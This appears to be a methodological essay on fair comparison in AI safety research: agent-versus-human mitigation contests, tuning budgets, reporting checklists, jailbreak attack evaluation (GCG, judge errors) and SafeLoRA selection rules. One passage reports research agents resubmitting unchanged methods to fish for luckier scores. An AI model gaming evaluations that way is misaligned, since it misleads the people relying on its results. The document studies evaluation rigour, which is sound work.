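The difference in the number of trials could by itself explain why the agents won on all seven faults. If all the methods had been drawn independently from the same range of quality, the m/(m + n) rule would give the agents, with 152 methods against seven human ideas, a 96 percent chance of having the best method for jailbreaks. Their chance of winning on all seven faults would be about 77 percent. The calculation is rough, because the agents built on earlier methods and many human ideas tied at zero, but it shows that seven wins out of seven are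 weak evidence that the agents had better ideas.

The agents' methods seem to work. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues report that the best one closed 67 percent of the gap, compared with 10 percent for the best human idea, a difference too large to attribute to lucky scoring. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. It is unclear how much of the lead came from the ideas and how much from the chance to fix them. The best human proposal for deception, for example, describes its settings as starting values to tune, but its author never saw a score to tune them by.

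The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents were working, so this took up to 32 agent-hours, compared with the eight hours each person had. If the agents had produced methods at an even pace over 48 hours, they would have evaluated about 20 methods by then, and about 45 before they passed the seven human ideas on jailbreaks. Reward hacking was the only fault where the agents needed no long search, because all five human ideas scored zero and the agents had a method above zero almost immediately.

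Having many trials also led agents to resubmit unchanged methods in the hope of a luckier score, which happened in 26 of 1,601 cases. One of these resubmissions reached the top three for its fault, but none became the reported winner.

The study also includes a better-matched experiment. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), the earlier version on Anthropic's website, describes 30 searches that began from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups had the same tools, rules and feedback, and they did about equally well. This is good evidence that agents with many scored trials gain little from a human starting point. It does not show that people have worse ideas, because the agents could abandon the human idea after a fair try. In a related test on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas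 made their early methods more varied, but the agents converged again within about 20 methods.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the main contest is not a direct comparison, and the later version's abstract calls the human methods "one-shot". A fairer contest would let people see their scores and revise. The team could also compare the human ideas with each agent's first proposal, made before any scores came back.

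## What should a paper report so that readers can check the comparison?

For every method it compares, a paper should report how many settings the team tried, how much compute the team used, which data it used to choose the final version, and how the result changes with the budget. Readers can judge the contest between AI agents and human researchers only because Chen and colleagues published how many methods each side submitted and what feedback each received. Audits of related fields suggest that papers rarely give these details, especially for the baseline.

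### A one-page reporting table

The comparison in this table is invented. A team has a new method for training a language model to resist jailbreaks and tests it against an older method on 1,000 harmful requests. The last column gives the error that readers can detect from each row.

| Item | New method | Baseline | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings searched | Learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, penalty from 0.01 to 1 | Published defaults | A range that leaves out a method's good values |
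| Settings tried, including failures | 20, of which 3 failed | 1 | A lead that comes from a longer search |
| Who tuned it | Its inventors, over three weeks | The same team, in an afternoon | A baseline that nobody on the team knew how to use |
| Training compute used | 25 runs, 500 GPU-hours | 5 runs, 100 GPU-hours | A lead that comes from more training |
| Extra compute per answer | None | None | A lead that comes from extra calls to the model |
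| Data used for selection | 1,000 separate validation requests | None | A choice made on the test requests |
| Attack | Adapted to the method for two days | Adapted to the method for two days | A defence that faced only a weak attack |
| Attack success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 6%, 12%, 20% | 9%, 17%, 26% | A ranking that reverses at another budget |
| Scoring | Judge model, successes checked by hand | Judge model, successes checked by hand | A judge that misreads one method's answers |
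| Seeds and 95% interval at 100 attempts | 5 seeds, ±2.5 points | 5 seeds, ±2.7 points | A lucky seed or too small a test |
| Harmless requests refused | 4% | 4% | Safety gained by refusing too much |

The new method's 25 runs are the 20 trials plus five repeats of the best setting with new seeds. The baseline's five runs all use the default settings.

The count should include failed runs because they use up trials, and a developer who adopts the method will probably have failures too. The compute row should give the amount each method actually used, not the limit the team set. *Winning by Peeking* points out that printing the actual time next to the nominal limit is enough to show when nobody enforced the limit.

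The number of attempts matters partly because judge models make mistakes. Suppose a judge flags 1 percent of harmless answers as harmful, and its mistakes are independent. An attack with 100 attempts per request would seem to succeed on 63 percent of requests, even against a model that never gave a harmful answer. Beyer and colleagues therefore want papers to distinguish attacks that get many attempts from those that get one, and to allow for the judge's error rate. They also compared two common judges on more than five million answers and found that the gap between them varied by up to 24 percent from model to model. They recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence.

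### How one missing row hides a false gain

If the team leaves out the number of settings it tried, nothing in the paper suggests a problem. Readers see attack success rates of 20 and 26 percent, a difference more than three times its standard error. They also see that the team ran five seeds for each method and chose its settings on separate data.

Suppose the two methods are equally good, and each one's success rate has a standard deviation of 3 points across settings. The best of 20 settings is on average 1.87 standard deviations, or 5.6 points, better than a typical one. If the baseline's defaults are only typical for its range, a search that reliably finds the best setting would produce nearly the whole lead. The team could check this by giving the baseline 20 trials as well. If the baseline's success rate then fell to 21 percent, the remaining lead would be 1 point, with a standard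 error of 1.8.

More test requests would only have measured the misleading 6-point gap more precisely. Reporting the total compute would not have exposed the problem either. From a total of 600 GPU-hours and 20 GPU-hours per run, a reader can work out that the team made 30 runs, but not that 25 of them were for its own method.

### What conferences ask for

NeurIPS (2026), one of the main machine-learning conferences, rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist. Four of the 16 questions bear directly on budgets:

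- Does the paper provide code and data? The guidelines ask for scripts that reproduce the results of both the new method and the baselines.
- Does it specify the training details, including the hyperparameters and how the team chose them?
- Does it report error bars or other information about statistical significance?
- Does it give the compute for each experiment? The guidelines also ask for an estimate of the total, and whether the project used more compute than the paper reports, for example on failed experiments.

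None of the four questions covers the number of trials per method. The invented team could truthfully answer "yes" to all of them without revealing that it tried 20 settings for its own method and one for the baseline, since "We used the published defaults" correctly describes how it chose the baseline's settings. A "no" with a proper justification is also acceptable and generally not grounds for rejection.

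Conferences on natural language processing (NLP) once had a more specific rule. Their earlier checklist, reprinted in *NLP Reproducibility For All* (2023), required papers to report the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the range searched for each hyperparameter and the method of choosing values. Most of these items match a list that Dodge, Card and colleagues had proposed alongside their formula for expected validation performance. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for these conferences, partly based its current checklist on the earlier one. Its question on experiments is broader, covering the set-up, the hyperparameter search and the best values found, but it doesn't mention the number of runs.

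*REFORMS* (2023), a reporting standard for scientific studies that use machine learning, comes closest to a rule on equal tuning. It warns that baselines may be weak if researchers did not select them by the same procedure as the new model, and that weak baselines can make the new model's benefit misleading.

### Guidance for robustness tests

Robustness researchers have more detailed rules, but these mostly cover the attacker's budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, recommends stating exactly what the attacker may do, adapting attacks to the defence and publishing every attack setting. It also recommends plotting attack success against how much the input is altered, and checking that more attack steps would not raise the success rate. This information shows readers whether a defence survived a serious attack, but not how hard the team tuned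 the defences it compared.

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every image classifier in its ranking, so teams can't choose weak settings for the attack. It also accepts results from stronger attacks, in case AutoAttack misses a weakness. It sets no limits on training data or compute.

For language models, Beyer and colleagues want papers to match budgets or success rates and to show how attack success changes with compute, for both the baselines and the new method. Papers also need to publish small software choices, because two teams could use the same attack with the same number of steps and still report very different results. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, the gradient-based attack, on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable versions of the chat template (the format that marks who is speaking), the filter for forbidden characters and the numerical precision. Its success rate ranged from 71 to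 85 percent, and it fell to 47 percent without a system message.

Beyer and colleagues want conference organisers to make such rules mandatory and to write separate ones for each subfield. They argue that authors are less likely to take a general checklist seriously if parts of it are unrealistic or irrelevant to their work.

### How often do papers report tuning?

Dodge, Card and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading NLP conference. Of these, 74 percent reported at least some of the best-performing hyperparameter settings, but only 10 percent reported how many settings were tried and 8 percent the ranges searched.

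Reporting is worse for baselines. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) reviewed papers on predicting which parts of a program contain faults. Of these papers, 73 percent discussed tuning their own model, but none gave the best settings for the baselines, and 94 percent did not give the ranges searched for them. Some teams may have tuned their baselines without reporting it, but readers can't tell which ones did.

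Many papers also leave out how much compute they used. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) describes an audit of 240 NLP papers that mentioned their GPUs. Only 38 percent gave any indication of GPU usage, such as running time or number of runs, and these details generally could not be converted into GPU-hours without further assumptions.

None of these audits covers AI safety specifically, so the rates there may differ.

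Readers can sometimes estimate a missing budget. Dodge, Card and colleagues did this for a paper that introduced a new model for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They ran their own random searches and estimated how many trials each model needed, on average, to match its published score. The simplest baseline needed 2 and the new model needed 20, which suggests that the original team had tuned its own model more. With larger searches, every model did substantially better than its published score, and the best model changed with the budget. But the original paper did not report its search ranges, so Dodge, Card and colleagues had to guess them, and their estimates depend on those guesses.

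### Do checklists improve reporting?

Readers can rely on a checklist only if authors answer it accurately. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the published checklists of 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025. Authors answered "yes" more often to questions about experiments than to those about risks or human participants. But when main-track authors had to explain a "no" answer, 45 percent of the explanations were empty or at most ten words long. In 15.5 percent of main-track papers, authors answered "yes" to a detailed question after ruling out the general question it belonged to.

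Length is a crude measure of quality, since a few words can explain why a question does not apply. The contradictions are clearer evidence of carelessness. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a form that disables the follow-up questions, which would prevent the contradictions.

Authors also have a reason to answer "yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), which found that, among 10,405 submissions, papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. Better papers may justify more "yes" answers, but some authors had given the same answer to every question.

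*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that a checklist "verifies intention, not execution". Someone who invented the results could fill it in just as easily. In 2024, NeurIPS tested an AI assistant that helped authors compare their checklist answers with their papers. Such a tool can find a missing error bar but can't verify that a reported one came from real runs.

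### A safety method whose result depends on the selection rule

Developers often fine-tune a model for a task, which can weaken its safeguards. SafeLoRA and SaLoRA are modified versions of LoRA meant to prevent this. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original experiments on the two methods differed in the layers trained, the number of added weights, the learning rate and the length of training. The experiments also used different harmful questions and judges. The published scores therefore can't show which method is safer.

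Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran their own comparison of SafeLoRA and ordinary LoRA on four models with up to 8 billion parameters and four tasks whose answers a program could check. For each model and task, they tried four settings and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, which gave 20 candidates. To measure harm, they had a judge model, Llama Guard, check the answers to 1,840 unsafe requests and calculated the share it flagged.

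They always chose the LoRA checkpoint with the highest task accuracy. For SafeLoRA, they made the choice in two ways, once by accuracy and once by lowest harm. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on three of the tasks, with task accuracy first and harm second:

| Task | LoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 68.5%, 6.9% | 67.8%, 3.2% | 49.7%, 2.5% |
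| Science questions | 74.1%, 3.6% | 69.9%, 6.7% | 67.7%, 3.3% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 90.8%, 7.8% | 90.7%, 10.0% | 90.4%, 7.1% |

When the same rule chose the checkpoints for SafeLoRA and LoRA, SafeLoRA more than halved the harm on mathematics with almost no loss of accuracy. On science, the same rule made SafeLoRA look nearly twice as harmful as LoRA. Choosing SafeLoRA's least harmful checkpoint instead made it look slightly safer than LoRA, although that difference is within the noise.

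When both methods' checkpoints were chosen by accuracy, SafeLoRA had the lower harm score in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and task. When only SafeLoRA's checkpoint was chosen by harm score, it had the lower harm score in 15. The second comparison also favours SafeLoRA through luck, because its checkpoint was chosen and scored on the same unsafe requests. A paper that didn't report how checkpoints were chosen would hide both advantages.

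Some of the 16 results are unreliable because models trained to give one-word or one-letter answers often replied incoherently to the unsafe requests, and Llama Guard flagged many of those replies as harmful. On the two tasks with full-length answers, the counts are 6 and 7 out of 8, so the selection rule changed the winner only once there. The results also depended on the benchmark. After training on mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the original on one set of unsafe requests and less safe on another.

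Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing settings by performance on the task, as a developer normally would, and then measuring safety. Both methods then follow the same selection rule, but one may still get a more extensive search than the other. Their study varied only the number of added weights and which layers were trained, so a wider search might change the results.

### What full reporting and equal tuning would cost

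Reporting takes little compute. Dodge, Card and colleagues designed their recommendations so that a team only has to publish results it already has. Tuning every method equally can take far more compute. Testing 20 settings of one defence with a full-length GCG attack on each of 1,000 requests would take about 5 billion passes through the model. If conferences required this much testing for every method, few university groups could publish on defences.

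Small tests keep research affordable but can create work for other teams. Beyer and colleagues found papers that used only 40 or 50 requests from a larger dataset, often without explaining the choice. A later team that wants a fair comparison has to rerun every baseline on the same requests. Beyer and colleagues suggest that each new dataset include a small fixed subset for quick experiments, and that papers use the full set for their main claims.

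Reporting unequal budgets does not make the comparison fair. The invented table shows that one method had 20 trials and the other had one, but not what the baseline would have scored with 20. But unequal budgets do little harm when the method with the smaller budget wins. As Dodge, Card and colleagues point out, giving that method more would not change the winner. A team that can run only one large search should therefore run it on the baseline.

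### Cheaper remedies

A shared tuning log is probably the most useful thing to report for the effort it takes. The training software can record the settings, validation score and compute of every run, including failed runs. Readers can then estimate what each method would have scored with a shorter search, and later teams can reuse the log instead of repeating the baseline's search. The log can still mislead readers if the team made earlier runs without recording them.

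A fixed trial limit is almost as simple. Under the normal approximation, ten random trials give a method 82 percent of the improvement that 20 would, so limiting every method to ten would lose little. Papers would still have to report compute, since the same number of trials can take different amounts of it, as with Muon and AdamW.

Organisers of a benchmark could also invite the inventors of each baseline to tune it. This guards against mistakes by people who don't know the method, such as the unsuitable β that Li used for SimPO. But inventors benefit from winning and may put in far more effort than others would, so they need a trial limit and a log too. Many inventors will also have moved on to newer work.

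Independent re-tests provide the strongest check, because the people who run them usually have no stake in the result, but they take the most work. A re-tester can choose bad settings too, so a re-test needs the same reporting table as the original paper. Re-tests may be getting easier to publish, since NeurIPS (2026) now lists "Negative Results" among its types of contribution. When money for re-tests is limited, it makes sense to start with the safeguards that developers are about to deploy.
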